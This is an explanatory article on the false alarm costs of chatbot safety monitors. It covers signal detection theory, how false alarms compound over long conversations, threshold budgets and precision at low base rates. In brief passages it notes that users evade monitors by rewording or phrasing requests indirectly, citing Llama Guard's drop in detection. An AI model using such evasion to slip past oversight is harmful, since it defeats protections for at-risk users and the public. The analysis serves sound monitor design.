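# False alarm costs of conversation safety monitors over long interactions

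## What a conversation safety monitor does and how it errs

A conversation safety monitor is an automated system that reads a person's exchange with an AI chatbot, scores it for danger, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The danger may be to the user, as with suicidal intent, or to other people, as with a request for help building a weapon. OpenAI runs monitors on ChatGPT, and Anthropic runs them on Claude. The response to an alarm ranges from a helpline number on the screen to a report to the police.

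A monitor can fail to flag a real danger, which is a miss, or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm. Misses get more news coverage. A single false alarm usually does little harm, but when a monitor checks every message, even a very low false alarm rate per message can make at least one false alarm likely over a few hundred messages. False alarms burden users and the people who have to respond to them. They can also reduce safety if those people stop responding or users leave for a chatbot with no monitor. Setting the alarm threshold therefore means deciding how many false alarms to accept to catch one more real danger.

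### From a message to an action

A novelist who has spent forty turns drafting a book with a chatbot (a turn is one user message and the reply) might ask for a scene in which the narrator writes a suicide note. The message is harmless, but it contains most of the words that a person in danger would use.

The monitor is usually a classifier, which Anthropic described in December 2025 as a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations. It may read more than the novelist typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable, the company's most capable generally available series of models, cover everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and web search results. A stray page in the search results can therefore trigger a block.

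The classifier turns the text into a score. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at Anthropic. One classifier scores the user's input, and a second scores the reply as the chatbot writes it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as the estimate exceeds the threshold. A long reply goes through hundreds of these checks, any of which can end it. On real Claude traffic, a version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Almost all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so most of the increase was probably false alarms.

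The response to an alarm varies. In the simplest case, the system refuses and the user gets no answer. If the request was harmless, the user loses a legitimate answer and sometimes money too. Anthropic, for example, charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including biology refusals, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If the monitor misses a dangerous request, the harm falls on whoever the weapon or malware eventually reaches.

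A gentler option is fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a product that uses both fallback and blocking. A request for a software exploit may go from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning is blocked outright. The user sees a notice and a label on the answer. After a mistaken fallback, the user still gets a weaker answer, but the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Because the flagged message is still in the conversation, switching back can set off the same false alarm again.

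The novelist will more likely see a crisis message, a banner that points to helplines. Anthropic's self-harm classifier is designed to flag fiction centred on suicide. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than fail someone who does. That preference is easy to defend here, because a false alarm means a click and perhaps some irritation for the novelist, while a miss could lead to a death. Once the banner has appeared, it won't appear again for about two hours. This limits the nuisance, but if real distress surfaces in that time, only Claude's own replies can point to help.

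Other alarms, called alerts, go to a person who is expected to act on them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a chain of alerts for threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then read it in context and dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer investigation, or ban the account. A banned user can appeal. A false alert takes a reviewer's time even if they dismiss it, and the user loses some privacy because a stranger has read the conversation. A user banned by mistake loses the account, at least until an appeal succeeds.

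Some alerts go to people outside the company. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced a system in which a small team reviews signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and contacts the parent if it finds acute distress. The company conceded that it would sometimes alarm parents when there was no real danger, but judged that better than silence. Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026) reported an extension to teenagers who break ChatGPT's rules on violence. Adults can name a trusted contact to be notified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user is first told that a notice may go out, reviewers aim to decide within an hour, and the notice contains no transcript. A mistaken notice frightens a parent or friend, and the user has to explain a private conversation to them.

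As a last resort, OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. *Helping people when they need it most* said that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. Mistaken referrals can lead police to investigate innocent users, and failing to refer a real threat can result in deaths.

Ending the chat is an unusual case because the chatbot itself decides, without a separate monitor. Anthropic introduced this ability mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, for use after repeated attempts at redirection have failed (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude has instructions not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk. The user can't continue that conversation but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message to branch off, so a mistake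 causes some disruption but doesn't lose the whole draft of a novel.

### Four outcomes

Every check ends in one of four ways. If the content is dangerous, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If the content is harmless, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Two rates summarise these outcomes. The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate. According to the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, other fields call the hit rate power or sensitivity and express the false alarm rate as one minus specificity.

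Neither rate means much alone. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test in which someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" to each. The score is perfect, but a person with total amnesia who says yes to everything would get the same score. The test can distinguish the two people only if it also includes new faces.

Tests of chatbots have the same problem. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and no parent alert arrived. These misses are serious, but a monitor that alerted every parent about every chat would have passed both tests, so the results can't show where OpenAI should set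 its thresholds. Anthropic reported both kinds of error for Claude Opus 4.5's own replies on suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless ones.

All of this assumes that somebody can say which cases are dangerous, and that is often hard. The banner on the novelist's screen is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to find people at risk, but a correct detection if it is meant to find talk of suicide. Experts also disagree with one another. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. They were judging the answers rather than the users, but a monitor's designers need similar labels, and any error rate they publish will reflect similar disagreement.

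### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, the standard tool for thinking about these errors, came out of military electronics. Acoustics Today (2021) recounts that Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s, and Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. David Green and John Swets extended the work, and their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the classic statement. Wixted traces the central idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement, so a lighter weight will occasionally feel heavier than a heavy one. Such an error comes from misleading evidence rather than a lapse of attention.

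The simplest version of the theory assumes that a monitor's scores for harmless turns follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, and that its scores for dangerous turns follow another with the same spread but a higher average. The two curves overlap. The monitor raises an alarm for every turn that scores above its threshold, whether the turn is harmless or dangerous.

The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures how well the monitor tells the two kinds of turn apart, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. Put the harmless average at zero, call the threshold c, and write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then:

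false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

hit rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

Suppose a monitor has d′ = 3 and a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for harmless turns. One percent of a normal distribution lies above that point, so 1% of harmless turns raise an alarm. The average score for dangerous turns is 3 standard deviations above the harmless average, which is 0.67 above the threshold, so the monitor catches about 75% of dangerous turns and misses the other 25%. The value d′ = 3 is a round number chosen for illustration and is not based on any company's product.

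Here is what happens to this monitor when the threshold moves, and then when the monitor itself improves:

| d′ | Threshold | Harmless turns that raise an alarm | Dangerous turns that raise an alarm | Dangerous turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 54% |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.0% | 95% | 5% |
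| 4 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% | 18% |

With d′ fixed at 3, reducing either false alarms or misses increases the other. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% more than doubles the misses. A monitor with d′ = 4 can make the same cut and still miss fewer dangerous turns than the d′ = 3 monitor did at a 1% false alarm rate.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. In the equal-variance case, hit rate = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. When d′ = 0, the curve is a straight diagonal and the monitor does no better than chance. As d′ grows, the curve bows towards the top left corner, where the monitor catches everything and raises no false alarms. Changing the threshold moves a monitor along its own curve, but reaching a higher curve requires a better classifier or more information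 for it to use.

People easily confuse how well someone tells two things apart with how readily they say yes. Wixted compares two hypothetical people on a face memory test. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other scores 98% and 50%. Both tell old faces from new about equally well, with a d′ of about 2, but the second person says yes more readily. Average accuracy across old and new faces hides this, because it is 84% for the first person and 74% for the second, which makes the first person's memory seem better. Likewise, a company that announces a higher hit rate for its monitor may have built a better monitor or only lowered its threshold.

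OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to the police under pressure after a Canadian case. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. Reviewers banned the account but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. The account's owner later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the same account today under the loosened criteria, and promised periodic reviews of the automated thresholds as well. The monitor had correctly flagged the account, and the error occurred at the second threshold, which the human reviewers applied. Looser criteria will catch more cases like this one but, unless the reviewers' judgement also improves, will also refer more people to the police who were never going to hurt anyone. O'Leary does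 not estimate how many more such referrals there would be.

Bell curves are an idealisation. A real classifier may output probabilities that cluster near 0 and 1, but this clustering alone matters little, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The tails are a bigger concern. A normal curve predicts few harmless turns above a threshold of 2.33, but crime fiction or toxicology homework may put far more there. Dangerous users can also reword their requests until the score drops, which moves the curve for dangerous turns closer to the curve for harmless ones.

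Harmless users also differ in their score distributions. If the novelist's ordinary turns score one standard deviation higher on average than everyone else's, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate for everyone else has a rate of about 9% for the novelist.

### What counts as one error

The example counts errors by the turn. One could equally count them by the message, the conversation (one continuous exchange, which companies often call a session), the user or the day, and the results would differ widely. One false alarm in a harmless conversation of fifty turns is an error rate of 2% by the turn and 100% by the conversation. If a monitor catches one of ten dangerous turns in a conversation, it has nine misses by the turn but one hit by the conversation. Counting by the conversation instead of the turn therefore tends to raise both the monitor's detection rate and its false alarm rate, and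 the difference between the two counts grows as conversations get longer.

Published figures on how common danger is show the same effect. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, but 0.07% of the people who use it in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The second figure is seven times the first, though both describe the same population. OpenAI added that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of such conversations. How many of the resulting alarms are correct depends on how rare the danger is.

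The right unit for counting false alarms depends on who has to deal with them. A user notices interruptions per conversation or per working day. A review team cares about alerts per day. If a monitor flags 1% of a million harmless turns in a day, the team gets 10,000 false alarms on top of any real ones.

Some risks are also visible only across several messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary unless they are read alongside something the user wrote earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. For such cases, the company keeps short, temporary notes on earlier warning signs, so the system's assessment also depends on the user's recent history. Parent alerts may work in a similar way. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute received them only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred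 that accumulated history triggered the alerts, not the severity of the teenager's latest message. If they are right, the alerts could have a low false alarm rate per account and still miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

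## How false alarms add up over a long conversation

The example monitor, with d′ = 3 and a threshold of 2.33, raises an alarm on 1% of harmless turns. Call this per-turn false alarm rate a. A harmless turn then passes without an alarm with probability 1 − a, here 99%. If the monitor's errors on different turns are independent, like separate rolls of a die, n harmless turns all pass with probability (1 − a)^n. Every other outcome includes at least one false alarm, so:

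per-conversation false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − a)^n

A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of harmless turns will still interrupt about 33% of harmless forty-turn conversations.

The expected number of false alarms is simpler. Each turn contributes a, so n turns contribute na.

| Harmless turns | Chance of at least one false alarm, a = 0.1% | Expected number, a = 0.1% | Chance of at least one false alarm, a = 1% | Expected number, a = 1% |
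|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.2 | 86.6% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 | nearly 100% | 10 |

When na, the number of turns times the false alarm rate per turn, is small, the chance of at least one false alarm is close to the expected number, because a conversation with one false alarm rarely has a second. At 200 turns and a 1% rate, the expected number is two, but 13% of conversations have no false alarms, so the chance of at least one is 87%.

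The average wait for the first false alarm is 1/a turns, where a is the false alarm rate per turn. That is 100 turns at a 1% rate and 1,000 at 0.1%. A few very long waits pull this average up, so at a 1% rate, half of first false alarms arrive by turn 69. Even after 99 turns without a false alarm, the chance of one on the next turn is still 1%.

These formulas count the alarms a monitor raises, but users may see fewer. If an alarm ends the conversation, there is no second one, and the two-hour pause on Claude's crisis banner can also reduce the number shown.

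False alarms add up in the same way when a product runs several monitors side by side. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then tried them in pairs, flagging a prompt if either monitor did. The pair that missed the fewest harmful requests flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts, close to the 2% expected if the two monitors' errors were independent.

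### How long real conversations are

Most chatbot conversations end well before turn 50. The 142,808 conversations in *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset drawn from five chatbot platforms, have a median of 2 turns and a mean of 4.6. In two older public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the median is a single turn. In a sample of 4,000 real customer service chats from *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the median was 3 user turns and the 95th percentile was 10. A per-turn false alarm rate of 0.1% produces a false alarm in about 1% of ten-turn conversations, so a company that considered only conversations this short could reasonably decide that 0.1% was good enough.

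Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, give a monitor many more chances to err. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the agents Claude Code and Codex. The median session contained one user request, and the 99th percentile was 137. The agents called tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, 25 times in the median session, 176 times at the 90th percentile and 1,438 times at the 99th. A monitor that checks only the user's messages can make one mistake in the median session, while one that also checks every tool result can make 26. Anthropic's checks on Fable are closer to the second kind, since they cover files and search results.

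*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions with similar averages, about 13 prompts and 111 tool calls each. Neither sample is typical of all programmers, because Zhu and colleagues recorded their own daily work and the developers in *SWE-chat* chose to log their sessions publicly.

Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, produce some very long conversations. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. If a user's message and the chatbot's reply together count as one turn (the paper counts them separately), the median length was 16 turns on Character.AI and 15 on Replika. The mean on Replika was 282 turns, because a few transcripts were extremely long.

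Here is what a per-turn rate of 0.1% would mean at some of these lengths, if errors were independent and the monitor made one check per turn or tool call:

| Setting | Median length | Chance of a false alarm | A longer case | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 3 turns | 0.3% | 10 turns (95th percentile) | 1% |
| Coding agent, user requests only | 1 request | 0.1% | 137 requests (99th percentile) | 13% |
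| Coding agent, tool calls only | 25 calls | 2.5% | 1,438 calls (99th percentile) | 76% |
| Replika | 15 turns | 1.5% | 282 turns (mean) | 25% |

Some conversations have no natural end. *RealCompanion* (2026) contains ten people's chats with a persistent companion, totaling 27,218 messages over 430 active days, or about 63 a day. If users sent half of those messages, each person averaged about 1,360 turns. Over 1,360 turns, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per turn would have a 74% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

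The false alarm rate a company reports per conversation also depends on how it defines a conversation. On the platform that *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) examines, each user had one continuous thread, which averaged 10.8 exchanges. When the researchers started a new session after every pause of at least 30 minutes, the average fell to 6.3. A false alarm rate of 1% per turn would give a per-conversation rate of about 10% under the first definition and 6% under the second, although users would get the same alarms.

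False alarms also add up across conversations. A user who starts five conversations a week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

### The error budget for a single turn

A designer can run the formula backwards, starting from the per-conversation rate that seems tolerable. Call that target A. The rate allowed on each turn is then:

a = 1 − (1 − A)^(1/n)

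Holding A at 1% over 50 turns requires a false alarm rate of at most 0.020% per turn, or about one in 5,000 harmless turns. Meeting this limit means raising the example monitor's threshold from 2.33 to 3.54, which lowers the monitor's chance of catching a single dangerous turn from 75% to 29%.

| Length over which the false alarm rate stays at 1% | Per-turn budget | Threshold | Single dangerous turns caught, d′ = 3 | d′ needed to catch 75% |
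|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 3.0 |
| 50 turns | 0.020% | 3.54 | 29% | 4.2 |
| 200 turns | 0.005% | 3.89 | 19% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 turns | 0.001% | 4.26 | 10% | 4.9 |

The last column shows how much the classifier would have to improve to avoid the extra misses. At 50 turns, d′ would have to rise from 3 to 4.2, which is a large improvement. Going from 50 turns to 1,000 requires only another 0.7, because the tail of a normal curve thins out quickly. If a real monitor's scores for harmless turns have a fatter tail, the threshold would have to rise further.

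A shortcut works without assuming independence. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. *TRACE* (2026) applies it to a chatbot's unsafe replies, whose small risks also accumulate over a long interaction. For false alarms, it means that a designer can divide the target by the number of turns. A 1% target over 50 turns gives 0.020% per turn, practically the same as the exact formula.

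The drop from 75% to 29% applies to a person who reveals danger once. If someone reveals it on five turns, and the monitor's chances of catching each turn are independent, it catches at least one just over 80% of the time at the 50-turn threshold and 64% of the time at the 200-turn threshold. The budget therefore reduces detection most when the danger appears in a single message, such as one mention of a plan to die.

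Five chances at detection may help less than this in practice, because a person who phrases one request indirectly will probably phrase the next one that way too. Karne prepared versions of 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, with the same intent. Llama Guard 3, an openly available monitor from Meta, flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the most indirect ones. A user who always writes indirectly could evade such a monitor repeatedly.

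Any false alarm budget also assumes a conversation length. If a conversation runs to 200 turns with a threshold set for 50, the chance of a false alarm grows to about 4%. A designer could raise the threshold as the conversation goes on, so that the total chance never passes 1%. But a dangerous message at turn 200 would then be more likely to get through than the same message at turn 2, which is hard to justify when some dangers emerge only after a long exchange.

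### Why false alarms cluster

A monitor's errors on different turns of the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, because the turns share a history. Once the novelist's scene with the suicide note is in the conversation, a monitor that rereads everything will score the same words again on every later turn. A mistaken fallback in Claude can repeat for the same reason.

Suppose that after each false alarm there is a 50% chance of another on the next turn, and that the overall rate is still 1%. False alarms then come in runs that average two turns, and about half as many runs begin. The share of 50-turn conversations with any false alarm falls from 39.5% to about 23%, but users in those conversations are more likely to face several.

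Differences between users have a similar effect. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmless 50-turn conversations have a per-turn false alarm rate of 0.5%. The other 100 belong to crime novelists, toxicology students and others whose ordinary turns score about one standard deviation higher, which raises their rate to 5.5%. The average over all turns is still 1%.

| | Conversations | False alarms | Conversations with at least one | False alarms per conversation |
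|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 395 | 0.5 |
| Most users, at 0.5% | 900 | 225 | 200 | 0.25 |
| High-scoring users, at 5.5% | 100 | 275 | 94 | 2.75 |
| Both groups together | 1,000 | 500 | 294 | 0.5 |

The total stays at 500 because expected numbers add up whether or not the errors are independent, so a review team that had to read every alert would have the same amount of work. But the false alarms are spread much less evenly across users. About a hundred fewer conversations have a false alarm, while a tenth of the users now receive 55% of all false alarms, and almost everyone in that tenth gets at least one within 50 turns.

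A per-turn rate therefore puts only loose limits on the per-conversation rate. With a 1% rate over 50 turns, the per-conversation rate could be anywhere from 1%, if each affected conversation triggers an alarm on every turn, to 50%, if no conversation has more than one. Dividing the per-conversation budget by the number of turns keeps false alarms within budget anywhere in this range, but if errors cluster heavily, the threshold will be higher than necessary and the monitor will miss dangerous turns for no benefit.

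Some evidence suggests that the behaviours monitors look for cluster. For *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues had annotators mark signs of unhealthy emotional dependence in 114 conversations with companion chatbots. The signs appeared in 9.8% of user turns and 63.2% of conversations. The median user had contributed 47 messages, including the chatbot's, or about 23 user turns. If each turn independently had a 9.8% chance of showing a sign, 91% of conversations of that length would contain at least one. The lower observed figure suggests that the signs cluster in certain conversations, although many very short chats would also reduce it. These were real behaviours, not false alarms, but a monitor that misclassifies ordinary affection as dependence would probably also concentrate its errors among the most affectionate users.

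### How a measured rate can mislead

These calculations assume that the false alarm rate per turn, a, is known, but a rate measured on one sample may not hold outside it. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, depending on the monitor. Over 50 independent turns, a 1% rate would cause at least one false alarm in 39.5% of conversations, while rates of 2.0% and 3.6% would do so in 64% and 84%.

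Both samples were real messages to chatbots, and Karne filtered them the same way. But 79% of the LMSYS messages were in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat messages, and 28% of the LMSYS messages contained markers where personal information had been removed. Some of the extra alarms may also have been correct, since a filter for toxic conversations won't remove every harmful request.

Bringing the rate on LMSYS back down to 1% required thresholds so strict that they flagged only 0.2 to 0.5% of WildChat. These stricter thresholds let more harmful requests through. Karne had identified 344 requests that a chatbot refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Qwen3Guard, another open monitor, missed 245 of them with its WildChat threshold and 330 with its LMSYS threshold.

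Opening messages suited Karne's comparison of monitors on single requests, but they are a poor guide to long conversations. A monitor at turn 80 of a novel-writing conversation may also be reading the 79 earlier turns, while Karne's samples excluded even single messages of more than 512 tokens. Adding later turns from the same collections would help only a little, because more than 60% of WildChat conversations and 67% of LMSYS conversations consist of one prompt and one reply, according to *ThoughtTrace* (2026).

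Thresholds set on safety benchmarks can fail much more badly. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built a monitor that scores the whole conversation, partly by how far the conversation has drifted from its opening topic. They set the threshold for a simple version on CoSafe, a collection of attacks on chatbots, so that it caught 90% of the gradual attacks. When they then ran it on 120 ordinary multi-turn chats from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, it flagged all of them.

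The benchmark was mainly at fault. Every gradual attack in CoSafe has three user turns, while every comparison example has one. A one-turn conversation can't drift, so almost any drift was enough to tell the two groups apart. The drift threshold ended up at 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, which an ordinary chat would cross if it wandered a little.

Mishra and colleagues also made a benchmark in which every conversation has eight user turns, but matching the lengths didn't prevent false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the benchmark's attacks, one trained version of their monitor flagged 80% of ordinary ShareGPT chats and another flagged 100%.

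Mishra and colleagues then chose thresholds using 1,000 ordinary chats instead. Limiting false alarms to 1% lowered the first version's hit rate from 90% to 64%. The second version caught every attack with no false alarms. That result is less reliable than it sounds because they measured false alarms on the same chats they used to set the threshold. The threshold also rose only from 0.476 to 0.492, so a slight shift in the scores of ordinary chats could bring back many of the false alarms. They have not tested the second version on logs from real customers.

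Developers can set a monitor's threshold directly for the per-conversation false alarm rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a safe conversation as one error if the monitor raises an alarm at any step. For each possible threshold, they measure the share of labelled safe conversations with an alarm. They then choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps this share within the target, after a small correction for sample size. Because they measure the share on real sequences of turns, it already reflects any clustering of false alarms.

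With n safe conversations, the corrected false alarm rate can't fall below 1/(n + 1), even if none of them triggers an alarm. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 safe conversations, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. In tests on conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful replies, this method kept false alarms under control. But the scores came from Llama Guard, and the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations.

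The guarantee also holds only if future conversations resemble the sample. If Schirmer and colleagues' method sets a threshold on five-turn chats, the guarantee doesn't cover 200-turn sessions. They add that scores may drift systematically from one step to the next, in which case one threshold for all steps won't fit well.

Anyone who publishes a false alarm rate should therefore name the unit, which might be a turn, a tool call, a conversation or a user over a week. If the unit is a conversation, they should also say how long the conversations were and how they decided where one ended and the next began. It is just as important to describe the traffic, including the product, languages and dates, and whether the monitor saw opening messages or whole histories. A company could report either "1% of opening messages in WildChat" or "1% of coding sessions with 100 to 200 tool calls" as a 1% false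 positive rate, though these describe very different monitors. An average should also come with the rate for the worst-affected users, which in the two-group example is 5.5% per turn, compared with an average of 1%.

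## How many alerts are right when real danger is rare

A reviewer who opens an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That likelihood is the monitor's precision, or positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous, so it can't be calculated from the monitor's error rates alone. The false alarm rate, for example, is measured only on harmless turns.

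### From error rates to precision

If 500 of a million turns are dangerous, the example monitor, with d′ = 3 and a threshold of 2.33, catches 375 of them (75%). It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 999,500 harmless turns, or 9,995. Only 3.6% of the 10,370 alarms are right. A reviewer would read about 27 false alarms for every correct one, even though the monitor classifies 99% of harmless turns correctly.

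Counts of whole cases like these are known as natural frequencies. Bayes' rule does the same calculation with proportions. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and a for the false alarm rate. Out of N turns, Nb are dangerous, and Nbh of those raise an alarm. The other N(1 − b) are harmless, and N(1 − b)a of those raise one too. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels N:

precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)a)

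The ratio of correct alarms to false ones is simpler:

correct alarms / false alarms = b/(1 − b) × h/a

For the example monitor, h/a is 75, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 75, from 1:1,999 to about 1:27. The alarm is usually wrong, but a turn that triggers it is about 70 times as likely to be dangerous as a turn picked at random. That may be enough to justify showing a helpline number, but it is far from enough to justify calling the police.

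Here is what the threshold and the quality of the classifier do to precision, still with 500 dangerous turns in a million:

| d′ | Threshold | Dangerous turns caught | False alarms (rounded) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 421 | 22,700 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 375 | 10,000 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 3.09 | 232 | 1,000 | 19% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 147 | 200 | 42% |
| 4 | 2.33 | 476 | 10,000 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 3.09 | 409 | 1,000 | 29% |

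Improving the classifier from d′ = 3 to d′ = 4 without moving the threshold catches 101 more dangerous turns but barely changes precision. Even a monitor that caught all 500 dangerous turns would reach only 4.8% precision if it still flagged 1% of harmless turns. When danger is this rare, precision stays low until the false alarm rate falls. The better classifier helps mainly because it can use the higher threshold and still catch most dangerous turns.

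### The audit of Ash

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Half were from September 2025 and half from December, and all came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The chatbot can direct a user to a crisis line, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and shows a banner when it detects risk. The audit looked for conversations in which both safeguards had failed.

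An AI judge, a language model instructed to look for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, read each conversation four times. The judge is an auditing tool outside the live product, so its false alarms take up clinicians' time but don't interrupt conversations.

To measure the judge's errors, the researchers drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and gave them to clinicians who could not see the judge's or the classifier's results. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if the judge found risk in at least three of its four readings.

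| | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Clinicians found none | 5 | 589 | 594 |
| Total | 11 | 589 | 600 |

The judge caught all six real cases. It wrongly flagged five of the 594 others, a false alarm rate of about 0.8% (99.2% specificity). Because those five were among only eleven flags, its precision was 54.5%. Stamatis and colleagues accept this as a consequence of a deliberately sensitive setting, since clinicians check the flags afterwards. In all six real cases, the chatbot had already offered crisis resources.

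With only six real cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 54.1% to 100%, so the judge could be missing nearly half of such cases. The interval for specificity is much narrower, at 98.1% to 99.7%. The paper reports no interval for precision, but the same method gives a range of about 23% to 83%.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund a fifth author's research. The clinicians couldn't see the judge's decisions, which guards against one obvious bias, but the transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the labels.

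The 54.5% precision also depends on who uses Ash. One percent of the 600 conversations contained suicidal or self-harm content, which is unsurprising for a mental health product. If the judge made errors at the same rates on a general chatbot where 0.1% of conversations contained such content, precision would fall to about 11%. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag all 100 dangerous ones and about 840 harmless ones. The uncertainty in specificity alone gives this precision estimate a range of 5% to 25%.

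### How rare crisis conversations are

The best-known base rates for general chatbots are estimates OpenAI published in October 2025. Each week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appeared in 0.05% of messages, the same rate as the 500 in a million used above. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

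The next table applies the example monitor's rates, 75% hits and 1% false alarms, to each published figure:

| Cases | Base rate | Correct alarms per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash conversations, suicidal or self-harm content | 1% | 750 | 990 | 43% |
| ChatGPT users in a week, suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 113 | 999 | 10% |
| ChatGPT users in a week, psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 53 | 999 | 5% |
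| ChatGPT messages, suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 38 | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| ChatGPT messages, psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

The rows for users assume a 1% false alarm rate per user per week, which favors the monitor. If the rate were instead 1% per message, with independent errors, the monitor would wrongly flag about 39% of harmless users who sent 50 messages in the week. Even if it caught everyone at risk of suicide, fewer than one in 200 of the users it flagged would be at risk.

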